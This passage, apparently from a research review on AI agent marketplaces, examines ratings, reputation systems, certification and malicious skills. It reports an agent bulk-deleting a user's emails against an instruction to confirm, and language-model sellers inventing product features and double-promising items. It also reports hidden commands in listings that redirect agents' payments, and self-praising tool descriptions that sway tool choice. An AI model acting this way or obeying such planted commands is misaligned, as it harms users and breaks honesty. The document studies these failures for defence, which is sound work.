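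In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, one participant wanted a central body to issue labels so that not everyone could make up their own. Another worried that technical measures would overwhelm ordinary users or fail to interest them.

Labels and ratings have a better record outside AI. *When Life Gives You AI* reviews evidence that prominent hygiene grades moved diners toward cleaner restaurants and that published ratings changed which health insurance plans people joined. The paper notes that most of this evidence comes from goods whose quality buyers can judge through experience. This evidence is therefore a weak basis for predicting how people would respond to a label about something they can never check.

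### What people look at in a real store

There are predictions about how people browse agent stores, but little direct evidence. In particular, it is unclear how much weight people give to an agent's rank, popularity, ratings or developer's name.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, expect strong demand for information about how well agents perform. They think people will use word of mouth as well as benchmarks, because people will rightly worry that developers game the benchmarks. Some agents would then become known as especially good at particular jobs. The economists expect people to accept imperfect AI agents, as they do human ones, but to want to know when an agent is likely to fail. They also expect developers to find this hard to communicate.

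*Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) predicts that safety will become a primary way for agents to stand out, because users notice when safeguards work. It is an opinion article and offers no data. In its main example, Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent to confirm before acting on her inbox. The inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting emails in bulk.

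That example supports the prediction only for failures that people can see. Yue found out because her emails were disappearing. If the agent had secretly copied her inbox instead, she would have had no reason to switch to a safer competitor. Competition on safety seems most likely where a failure is obvious and the user knows which agent caused it.

### When an agent does the choosing

People may increasingly leave these choices to agents they already use. Shahidi and colleagues expect these agents to interview new ones, give them test tasks and compare their reviews. An agent can read a thousand listings, far more than a person would. But experiments so far suggest that agents are easily swayed by how a listing is written.

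A model deciding which tool to call usually sees each tool's name, description and required inputs, all written by the tool's developer. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much the wording matters. For tasks that each needed one tool, they added a second tool that worked identically and edited only the second tool's description. They ran each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the tool that came first, which gave 516 test cases.

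The table shows how many times more often each of two models correctly used the edited tool than the original. GPT-4.1 was one of OpenAI's main models in 2025, and Qwen2.5-7B is a small model that anyone can download.

| Text added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective tool for the purpose and should be used whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| It is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
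| OpenAI trusts it | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| More than 100,000 users trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| An example of how to use it | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| All of these, in a longer description | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Plain self-praise worked better than any other single edit. In a wider comparison of ten models, the most susceptible was o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It used tools with the self-praise about 17 times as often as their competitors. Faghih and colleagues suspect that reasoning may strengthen such preferences, but they say this needs further study.

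The order of the list also matters. When the two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. *BiasBusters* (2025) compared how models choose among interchangeable tools and found that most either strongly favoured one tool regardless of order or chose mainly by list position. Rewording the instructions changed which tools a model favoured but didn't remove the bias.

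If the tools are interchangeable, only the other developer is worse off. But the same habits can also lead a model to a tool that can't do the job. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two OpenAI models pairs of listings that differed in only one respect. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's chance of selection by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as a verifiable specification did. Some of the extra picks went to tools whose stated numeric limit was too small for the task. When the listings were identical, the models picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

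The models acting as buyers often didn't discount unverified claims as a sensible buyer would. An honest developer who publishes a careful specification could lose to one who writes four flattering phrases, even when the model has read both listings in full.

### Agents that ask questions first

A real agent could contact several sellers before deciding. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents could do this. Agents acting for up to 100 customers looked for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor among as many as 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities at the lowest price. The agents could search, send messages, receive proposals and pay.

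Asking businesses questions helped. Even with ordinary keyword search, the stronger commercial models did better than a buyer who took the cheapest business with the right menu without knowing its amenities. But most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. They accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

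GPT-4.1 showed almost no preference for the first business in a list of search results, but it strongly preferred the first tool in Faghih's tests. A search result only gives the agent someone to contact, while choosing a tool is a final decision. In both experiments, the model tended to take the first acceptable option when making its final choice. That would explain why the bias appeared in the proposals rather than the search results, though neither experiment tested this directly.

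Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat. Some invented awards and health ratings, which were about the closest thing in the market to a false safety claim. Others made up customer reviews, spread fear about competitors or hid commands to the buying agent in their descriptions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored the invented credentials and reviews, although a strongly worded hidden command sometimes worked on Gemini. Three weaker or older models were much easier to fool, and hidden commands often redirected all of their payments to the cheating business.

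Resistance to fake credentials is good for users but may not help honest developers. If an agent cannot check awards, its safest policy is to ignore them all, including the real ones. The experiment included no genuine credentials, so it can't show whether the stronger models could tell real credentials from fake ones or ignored all credentials.

### Do newer models choose better?

Bansal's results suggest that stronger models are less easily fooled by fake credentials, but not that they are more likely to wait for a second offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, was also among the quickest to accept the first proposal. In Wang's 2026 experiments, praise and list order still strongly affected choices. Neither paper covers the newest models, which may differ in some of these behaviors.

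*Toolflation* (2026) describes a test with more recent models. The buyers are two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of 20 markets, ten sellers, also AI models, compete for the buyers' business and rewrite their tool descriptions before each of nineteen rounds. Competing sellers did not respond in Faghih's and Wang's experiments, so this is a better test of whether exaggeration spreads once everyone can copy it.

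*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites work by Allouah and colleagues (2025), who found that AI shopping agents have systematic biases and that their choices depend strongly on the underlying model. Two users with the same needs may therefore end up with agents from different developers because they use different assistants. A developer could also suddenly lose customers when an assistant's maker updates its model, even if the developer's own agent has not changed.

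Marketplaces can remove some of these distortions. Wang found that models chose the capable tool more often when its limits appeared in structured fields, but sales text beside the fields reduced or erased the improvement. He suggests that registries list limits as fields, hide sales text from agents and randomize the order of listings. Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents assist people with high-stakes purchases rather than decide alone.

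However, a structured field doesn't stop a developer from entering a false number. Faghih and colleagues doubt that training models to be less sensitive to wording would solve the problem, because nothing ties a tool's description to what the tool does. They propose giving models a record of how each tool has behaved. Other agents could supply this information, and a trusted third party or a decentralized protocol could combine it.

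## Do ratings and track records reveal which agents are safe?

Buyers who can't check a developer's claims themselves can use feedback from earlier buyers to choose an agent. That feedback also gives developers a reason to behave well, because cheating may lose them future customers. Feedback can do both only if someone notices the harm and the developer keeps the same name long enough for later buyers to learn of it.

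### How repeated trade keeps sellers honest

Suppose the developer of the financial-news assistant could save $100 this month by leaving the fact-checker off. Her reputation earns her $300 a month more than an unknown assistant would earn, and she loses this premium permanently if users find out. If she values each month's income at 95% of the previous month's, the future premium is worth $300 × 0.95/0.05, or $5,700, to her today. Leaving the fact-checker off for a month is therefore profitable only if the chance of discovery is below $100/$5,700, or about 1.8%.

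Ratings increase what a developer loses when a user discovers a fault, because that user's bad experience can reach everyone who considers the assistant afterward. This works well for faults that users notice. If the assistant confuses two companies' results, somebody will probably complain within days, and the developer has a strong reason to fix it. If nobody can tell whether the fact-checker ran, the chance of discovery may be closer to one in a thousand, which would reduce the developer's expected loss to $5.70.

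Ratings can even work against safety. Users notice the delay a fact-checker adds but not the check itself, so a developer who switches the fact-checker off might see the assistant's ratings rise.

### How many harmless uses are enough?

Even if users notice every harm, rare harms take a long time to show up. If an agent causes harm in a share h of its uses, and each use is independent of the others, the chance of seeing n harmless uses in a row is

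(1 − h)^n

A hundred satisfied users are weak evidence that an agent is safe, because an agent that harms one user in a thousand would get through a hundred uses without incident about 90% of the time. Ruling out that harm rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 uses without harm, since an agent with that rate would have a harmless run that long only 5% of the time (n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999)). As a rule of thumb, the number of harmless uses required is three divided by the harm rate.

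Few agents have records anywhere near this long. Xiong and colleagues collected all client feedback recorded on three blockchains by 13 May 2026 under ERC-8004, the registry standard for agents. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records. If each represented a harmless use, they would rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 500. The average for agents with any feedback ranged from 2.0 records on Ethereum to 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain.

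The problem is worse when users overlook harm. If they notice and report one harm in ten, it takes about 30,000 uses without a complaint to rule out the same rate of harm. If they report one in a hundred, it takes about 300,000. If they never notice the harm, as when a developer secretly copies their conversations, no number of uses without a complaint can rule it out.

Comparing two agents is even harder. A standard statistical test needs about 47,000 uses of each agent to distinguish one that harms one user in 1,000 from one that harms one in 2,000, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

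An average rating can also hide rare harm. If an agent leaks one user's password and that user gives it one star, while 999 others give it five, its average is still 4.996. A marketplace could tell users more by listing the number of uses and the serious incidents reported, although for a hosted agent, perhaps only the developer knows the number of uses.

All of these figures depend on harm occurring at random, which is a reasonable assumption for bugs but not for malice. A dishonest developer can treat the first 3,000 users well and wait to harm someone with a large brokerage account. The earlier users' experience is then little evidence of how the agent will treat that person.

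The figures also hold only if the agent stays the same. Suppose the assistant gets 500 uses a month and its developer changes the model or the prompt every month. Each version gets only enough uses to rule out a harm rate above about 1 in 170, however long the agent has been listed. Adding the months together would help only if the changes didn't affect safety, which is what the user wants to find out.

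### Names that are cheap to replace

A bad record deters a developer only if she can't discard it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population of players who repeatedly meet at random and can each cooperate or take advantage of the other. Players can see one another's records, but anyone can drop a bad record by returning under a new name.

If the other players treated newcomers as well as established players with clean records, a cheat could escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players therefore have to treat all newcomers worse, including honest ones. Friedman and Resnick describe an arrangement in which newcomers accept poor treatment at first in return for a good reputation later. They proved that, when players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than this one.

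For agents, the dues are the months in which a new developer has few users. Suppose an established assistant earns $500 a month more than a new one, and a new one takes six months to catch up. Abandoning the old name then costs about $3,000. That may be enough to stop a developer from skipping a check to save $100, but not from selling her users' stored conversations for $5,000 and starting again under a new name. Making newcomers wait a year would raise the loss to $6,000 and deter this sale too, but every honest newcomer would also earn less for six more months.

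Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, which lets users trust newcomers at once but shuts out those who expect to earn little. A hobbyist who gives an agent away would probably not pay it. A related idea is a deposit that honest developers get back, which could deter misconduct by developers who have no reputation to lose.

Another option is a name that people get for free but cannot replace. An intermediary checks that each person receives only one, and encryption prevents the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Developers could then stay anonymous but couldn't start over under a new name. But a developer who made one honest mistake would also have to keep the name with that mistake on its record, and people might sell or lend names they don't need.

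Marketplaces can ask developers for legal identification, as the law sometimes requires for business sellers. This makes it harder for developers to return under a new name and gives injured users someone to pursue. It also deters developers who lack the right documents or who use a pseudonym for fear of harassment, and some of them may be building the safest agents.

### Tying a name to a version

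Even if a developer keeps the same name, users still need to know which agent a rating describes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists as an open research problem how to tie an agent's identity to its operator, model, payment wallet, service address and the person or firm legally responsible for it. Users need to know the operator to assign blame, for example, and the model and software to judge whether last month's ratings still apply.

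Digital signatures can link an agent to its developer. In A2A, Google's protocol for agents that work together, each agent describes itself in a file called an agent card. If the developer signs the card with a secret key, anyone can check that the holder of the key issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but the signature doesn't show that the description is true.

Developers can link ratings to a specific version of an agent with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file gives a different fingerprint. This works well for extensions, because users can calculate the fingerprint of the files they install and look up the ratings for those files. The developer of a hosted agent can publish a fingerprint of the prompt and code without revealing either, but users can't check that the server is running them. And if the provider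 of a rented model changes it without renaming it, the agent's behaviour changes but the published fingerprints don't.

ERC-8004 ties an agent's identity more firmly to its owner than to a particular version of the agent. The identity is a blockchain token that points to a registration file, which the owner can update. The version numbers in De Rossi and colleagues' sample file refer to communication protocols, not to the agent's model or prompt. In the forum thread on the draft, one developer pointed out that the language model isn't part of an agent's signature, although it can change the agent's behaviour significantly. Another noted that the standard includes no way to verify that a running agent follows its declared description.

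The owner can also transfer the token, and the feedback stays with it. Someone could therefore buy an agent for its good reputation and replace everything behind its address. This may be legitimate, as when one company buys another, but the existing ratings would still describe the previous owner's agent.

Even a marketplace that could detect every change to an agent would have to decide what to do with the old ratings. If it discards them, a developer who fixes a security hole loses her record, so she may put off the fix. If it keeps them, a developer can earn good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. Showing ratings for the current version beside the developer's longer record reduces both problems, although most versions will have too few ratings for users to learn much about rare harms.

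### Weighing the raters

Ratings are only as reliable as the people who give them, and a developer can create false accounts to praise her own agent. Security researchers call such accounts Sybil identities when one party controls many of them. If every account's rating counts equally, whoever creates the most accounts has the most influence over an agent's score.

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes an algorithm for networks where people download files from strangers. It gives more weight to the opinions of participants who are themselves well regarded. Each participant i starts with a private score for every other participant j, equal to the number of satisfactory downloads from j minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. The algorithm sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up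 to 1. The resulting c_ij is the share of i's trust that goes to j.

A participant's overall standing is the trust it receives from everyone else, weighted by their own standing. Because each standing depends on all the others, the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats the same step until the numbers settle:

new t_j = (1 − a) × (sum over i of c_ij × t_i) + a × p_j

Here t_j is j's standing, p_j is j's starting share of trust, which only a few participants chosen in advance receive, and a sets how much weight those participants get.

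To see how this affects fake accounts, suppose that Ann is the only participant trusted in advance and a is 0.2. Ann gives all her trust to Bob. Bob gives 90% of his trust to Ann and, by mistake, 10% to a fake account in a ring of fakes that trust only one another. The standings settle at about 47% for Ann, 38% for Bob and 15% for the whole ring. The ring's share depends on how much trust comes in from outside, so it would be the same whether the ring had two members or two thousand, and it would be zero if Bob hadn't made his mistake.

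In simulations, the algorithm sharply reduced the number of fake files that people downloaded, even when malicious participants worked together. But it is an imperfect fit for agent marketplaces. Someone has to choose which participants to trust in advance, and whoever does so gains much of the power of a store owner. Honest newcomers start with almost no standing. In a file-sharing network, the same people supply files and judge them, so supplying good files gives a person's ratings more weight. Most people who use agents don't supply anything, so the algorithm would have little basis for weighting their ratings. It would fit better where agents hire and rate other agents.

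It also doesn't catch harm that raters can't see. For example, an honest, well-regarded user will still give five stars to an assistant that secretly sells her conversation.

### What happened on an open registry

ERC-8004 offers a large public test of agent reputation, because anyone can read its records. Its design also lets an agent's owner ask a chosen validator to check a piece of work, perhaps by rerunning it, and return a score from 0 to 100. The registry for these checks wasn't yet running on any of the three blockchains, so clients had only identities and feedback to judge agents by.

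The rules for feedback changed between the draft and the deployed version. In the draft, by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent authorizes a client to leave feedback when accepting the client's task, and scores run from 0 to 100. De Rossi and colleagues warn that fake accounts could still inflate an agent's reputation, and they leave it to others to build systems for judging reviewers. An agent could presumably also refuse to authorize a client who seemed likely to complain. In the deployed version, which Xiong and colleagues studied, any account except the agent's owner or operator can leave feedback without having used the agent, and the score can be almost any number.

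Their study covers 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records. The table shows what they found on each blockchain.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no link to a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
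| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The payment and task fields are optional, so missing evidence doesn't prove that a reviewer never used the agent. Xiong and colleagues therefore also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of digital-dollar transfer that the usual agent-payment system requires, and found that only 6.2% had. The others might have used free agents, but their ratings look no different from those of people who never used the agent they rated.

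To find Sybil identities, the researchers traced which account first sent money to each reviewer and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source. Reviewers can share a source for innocent reasons, such as a company paying the first fees for all its customers. But the largest groups also reviewed long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents that still had feedback after the flagged reviews were removed, those reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

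The scores often can't be compared. On Ethereum, some clients gave scores labelled "review" on a scale of 0 to 5, and others used 0 to 100. On Base, 764 scores were above 100, and 730 of these were labelled as revenue.

Distorting an average also costs very little. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating can move the average to any target τ if its value is

(n + 1)τ − nm

The agent with 1,552 records had an average of 99.9, which one rating of about −155,000 would reduce to zero. Limiting scores to 100 prevents this, but the median agent would still need only one extra perfect score to reach an average of 90. On Base, submitting that score costs about a quarter of a cent. The median agent there had received about 70 cents in traceable payments, which is little to steal but 259 times the cost of submitting the score.

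Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, examined the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, using records from 29 January to 9 April 2026. Only 67 listed a service clients could use, and 628 had feedback. One client wrote 645 of the 980 feedback records, and the five most active clients wrote 92% of them. Only 18 agents had feedback from more than one client, so the reputation of almost every agent with feedback reflected a single client's opinion.

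Under 1% of agents in this study have a service, while Xiong and colleagues found that 3% of agents on Ethereum have both a valid file and a service. The samples probably explain much of the difference. More than 13,000 agents appeared on Ethereum on the registry's first day, so the first 10,000 must be mostly launch-day registrations. Neither figure measures how many agents would answer a request, because both are based on declared services.

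The registry was only a few months old and still growing, and such figures could improve. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 386,665 identities, more than twice as many as Xiong and colleagues did. A separate forum analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, also found many inactive agents and no self-sustaining network of trust. These results come from a system where anyone can create both agents and reviewers for a few cents, so they are a poor guide to ratings in a store that admits only paying customers as reviewers.

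### Repairs and their limits

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed rating scales, a cap on each reviewer's influence, and feedback that refers to a real payment or task. They also suggest grouping accounts funded by the same source and making influence more expensive as more money depends on the score.

Each repair makes cheating harder, but some have side effects. Requiring proof of payment makes fake reviews more expensive but doesn't prevent them, because a developer can pay her own agent from a second account and lose only the fees. It also excludes reviews from people who use free agents. Another proposed repair is to replace the average score with the median, which a few extreme scores barely change. But the median also hides rare, accurate reports of harm, so an agent that leaks a password once in every thousand uses can still have a perfect median score.

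A more detailed record could include how each task was checked, from a quick automated test to an expert's review, and keep separate scores for different kinds of work. A good record of fixing bugs would then not automatically qualify an agent as a security auditor, and a marketplace could require stricter checks for riskier jobs. This is only a proposal so far, and although it would make feedback more informative, someone would have to pay the experts, and new agents would still start without a score.

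### Penalties that rely on complaints

Marketplaces could also use complaints to decide which sellers to demote. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, 2026) simulated this in a market where language models write product listings and compete for sales. The products came from real brand catalogues, so the researchers knew which advertised features were true. The marketplace had access only to complaints, some of them from buyers who hadn't been misled.

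Telling the sellers not to invent product features did little to stop them. Under competitive pressure, the four models invented between 63% and 80% of the features they added to their listings. Buyers can't check many of these features, such as "clinically tested".

A simple penalty for every complaint hurts honest sellers, because they get some mistaken complaints too. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints up to a threshold, τ, set a little above the normal rate of mistaken ones. Above it, the seller's reputation falls by

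c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for well-regarded sellers, on the assumption that buyers scrutinize them less and so complain less often when misled. The researchers assumed the size of this effect rather than measuring it.

They ran the market with 30 sellers for five rounds and repeated it 30 times. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under each of three established reputation-tracking methods. Buyers also did better overall than under any of the alternatives, partly because dishonest sellers lost reputation and sold less.

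The penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. They fabricated much less only when a note added to their instructions after their score fell prompted them to reconsider whatever might have hurt their reputation and sales. When the note stayed for the rest of the run, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for two open models and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones. A marketplace can't normally add such a note to an agent that runs on someone else's server. Human developers might respond to lost sales without a note, but the simulation didn't include human developers.

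The rule also fails when complaints carry too little information. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, and the threshold was about 7.5%. A seller who wants to avoid any penalty can therefore fabricate a share f of the added features, where

f = 0.025 / (d − 0.05)

and d is the share of misled buyers who complain. If 30% of them complain, the seller can invent 10% of the features without penalty. If 10% complain, the figure is 50%, and at 7.5% the seller can invent everything. For a fact-checker that never runs or a conversation that the developer secretly keeps, d may be close to zero. The marketplace would then be punishing sellers for noise.

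### When a completed sale hides a broken promise

Some marketplaces may prefer to count completed jobs, since these are harder to fake than opinions. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) simulates a second-hand market where this count can mislead. Agents buy and sell goods for their owners, negotiate, leave ratings, and confirm each sale. The simulator also keeps a hidden record of each item's owner and condition, so the researchers could compare sellers' promises with the facts.

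The researchers first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents on a single model. They then made copies of each market, and in each copy one of five models took over the same 20 agents for another seven days. These agents received ordinary instructions, which told them to describe goods truthfully, either alone, with added deadlines, or with added orders to exploit other traders. There were 45 runs, one for each combination of market, model and instructions.

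Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals the tested sellers agreed to ended in the completed sale of an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the sellers were ordered to exploit others, the share was 33.4%. It rose most for GPT-5.4, from 13.9% to 55.5%, while GPT-5.5 changed little, from 13.1% to 16.2%.

The platform recorded 86% of all agreed deals as completed under ordinary instructions and 83% under orders to exploit. A buyer who chose sellers by completion rate would have had almost no warning.

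Much of the misconduct also occurred without any instruction to cheat. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107. An honest developer who tells an agent to close more deals could therefore make it more likely to double-promise items while also adding more deals to its track record.

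False claims about reputation did less damage. In the three original markets, agents made 282 claims about ratings or past sales that the platform's records didn't support, and no other agent acted on any of them. A trader could check these claims against a profile, unlike a claim about a guardrail.

The 15.4% and 33.4% are the platform's figures and don't account for buyers rejecting bad goods. Wang and colleagues also calculated that nearly all of these sales would fail if every inspection before confirmation revealed the problem and the buyer then refused the item. Without that assumption, instructing a tested agent to exploit others raised its average earnings from $20 to $33 a week. With it, earnings rose only from $17.65 to $18.18. Inspection works for a used phone because the buyer can see the scratches before confirming the sale, but a user of a hosted agent can't inspect what its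 server did with her conversation, before or after she leaves a rating.

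## What do marketplace reviews and outside certificates tell a buyer?

Buyers who can't inspect an agent can sometimes rely on someone else's inspection. A marketplace operator may examine an agent or extension before listing it. An outside assessor may test it and issue a certificate, a signed statement that the agent or its developer met a standard. Either check is useful to a buyer only if good agents pass much more often than bad ones and the agent she uses is still the one that passed.

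### What operators check

Before listing a product, a marketplace operator can check who publishes it, what its files contain, whether it follows the marketplace's rules and whether it asks for more access than it needs. Some directories check very little. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two large directories that gather skills from public code repositories without vetting them centrally.

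ClawHub introduced automatic checks in early 2026. According to OpenClaw, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal examines each new skill and uses a language model to summarize what the code does. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, adds a warning to those rated suspicious and blocks downloads of those rated malicious. It also rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw told users at the time that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe.

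By June 2026, OpenClaw was using three scanners. A language-model reviewer called ClawScan weighs their results along with each skill's origin and history, then gives the final verdict. Each listing also has a "Skill Card" showing the publisher, the skill's abilities, its source and the scan results. ClawHub verifies this information instead of copying it from the developer's description. Koc, Rivera and colleagues report in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) that digital signatures were still only a proposal.

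Phone apps declare the permissions they need, so a reviewer can compare those permissions with the code. Skills rarely do this. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) searched about 64,000 ClawHub skills for signs of twelve sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using passwords. Of the 153,986 signs it found, only 450 came from a field where the developer had declared the ability. The rest came from wording elsewhere in the skill's text. The study didn't run the skills, so some of these signs may be harmless mentions.

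Reviewers have even less to examine when an agent sends data to a server they can't see. Custom GPTs, the agents in OpenAI's GPT Store, can call outside services. OpenAI requires these GPTs to link to a privacy policy but doesn't review what the policy says, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). Of the 109 outside domains in that study, 92 had a policy that the researchers could open. *Do No Harm?* (2026) found an accessible policy for only 73 (43%) of the 170 medical GPTs it examined that could call outside services. The first study counted domains and the second counted GPTs, so the lower share doesn't show that compliance got worse.

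Products also change after an operator has approved them. Some marketplaces only link to code stored elsewhere. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that 21,800 skills listed in marketplace indexes no longer existed in the linked repositories. ClawHub stores its own skills, but Xiong and Zhang report that the public archive that let outsiders compare versions became inaccessible between March and June 2026 and was still offline on 19 July. With hosted products, the operator may never see the change. Koc and colleagues summarize a study of 90,194 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which found that a skill's server could change after Amazon had approved the skill.

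Marketplaces can be effective at removing malicious skills once somebody reports them. The two directories removed all 157 that Liu and colleagues reported. But Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a malicious ClawHub skill still available in mid-May 2026, although another security firm had disclosed it in March. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, suggests that marketplaces publish how long they typically take to disable a harmful extension, backed by records that an independent reviewer can sample.

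### The malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw says that people tried to publish skills containing known malware as soon as ClawHub opened, and it concedes that agent skills deserve their reputation for being insecure.

In its own account of the audit, Koi attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills described earlier to what appears to be a single campaign. Many posed as tools for cryptocurrency, YouTube or personal finance, and the main malware stole passwords, browser data and digital wallets. By 16 February 2026, ClawHub had grown from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. The malicious share had fallen from about 12% to just under 8%, but the number of malicious skills had more than doubled. Unit 42 also cites a report by the security firm Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks.

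These reports led ClawHub to start scanning, which reduced the problem but did not end it. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two stole data from Mac computers, and another steered people toward financial products that paid its publisher a commission. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so we know that the scanners missed some malicious skills, but not how often.

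A few publishers seem to account for much of the harm. Liu and colleagues studied directories other than ClawHub and found that one actor produced 54% of the malicious skills they confirmed. *Technical Report* (2026), which manually confirmed 76 malicious skills in an old copy of ClawHub, notes that bad actors often upload many skills at once and republish the same skill under new names. Checking who publishes a skill might therefore prevent more harm than scanning the files again, if banned publishers can't easily return.

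Koi and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against malicious software, so they benefit when people worry about it. But their findings match OpenClaw's own account, and OpenClaw had a strong incentive to play the problem down.

### How often does review miss something?

The most direct way to measure a review process is to submit products that ought to fail. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson, Liao and colleagues submitted 234 Alexa skills that broke Amazon's own content or privacy rules, and Amazon approved all of them. Google approved 148 of 381 similar products for its voice assistant, or 39%. The study is old and tested rule-breaking rather than malware, so its rates don't carry over to today's agent marketplaces.

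Recent studies of agent marketplaces mostly count the malicious items already on sale. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills in seven registries, and two reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Of these, 262 were in three registries that claimed to run security checks. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that 82 of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces hid malicious code behind ordinary functions. The table lists these counts with those from ClawHub and Liu's two directories.

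| Source | Skills examined | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, ClawHub, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 | 824 | Just under 8% |
| Liu and colleagues, two directories, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills*, seven registries | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, three marketplaces | 134,934 | 82 | 0.06% |
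| Koc and colleagues, ClawHub's automated verdicts, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |

Koi's shares are much higher than the others, mainly because one campaign targeted a small, new marketplace. Definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues, for instance, ran suspicious skills in a confined environment and counted only those whose behaviour pointed to deliberate abuse. The other shares are mostly minimums, since researchers count only what their detectors flag. For the older custom GPTs, Liu and colleagues cite a study by Shen and colleagues that found 2,051 policy violations among 755,297 GPTs (0.27%), but a violation could be harmful text rather than theft.

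None of these counts gives the error rate of a review. Let q be the share of submissions that are malicious, m the chance that reviewers approve a malicious one, and r the chance that they reject an honest one. The malicious share of the listed products is then

qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − r))

Suppose reviewers never reject an honest product. If 0.3% of submissions are malicious and the reviewers approve everything, 0.3% of the listed products are malicious. If 3% of submissions are malicious and the reviewers stop 90% of them, about 0.3% of the listed products are still malicious. A store that reviews carefully but attracts many malicious submissions can therefore look the same as one that reviews carelessly but attracts few. Outsiders would need to know what each store rejected to tell them apart.

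For a buyer choosing from the listings, though, the malicious share is the relevant figure. When 0.3% of skills are malicious, a person who installs 20 at random has about a 6% chance of installing at least one of them.

### What a clean scan is worth

ClawHub's three scanners rarely flag the same skills. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, a code scanner looks for dangerous patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive access. Koc and colleagues compared the scanners' results on 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 49% of them, VirusTotal 8% and the code scanner 7%. All three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

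Under the final verdicts, 25,504 skills, or 38%, were suspicious. A buyer who ignores this warning gets no benefit from it, but avoiding all of these skills means giving up more than a third of the marketplace, including many useful skills from honest developers. The verdicts come from a language model rather than people, so the dataset can't show how many are right.

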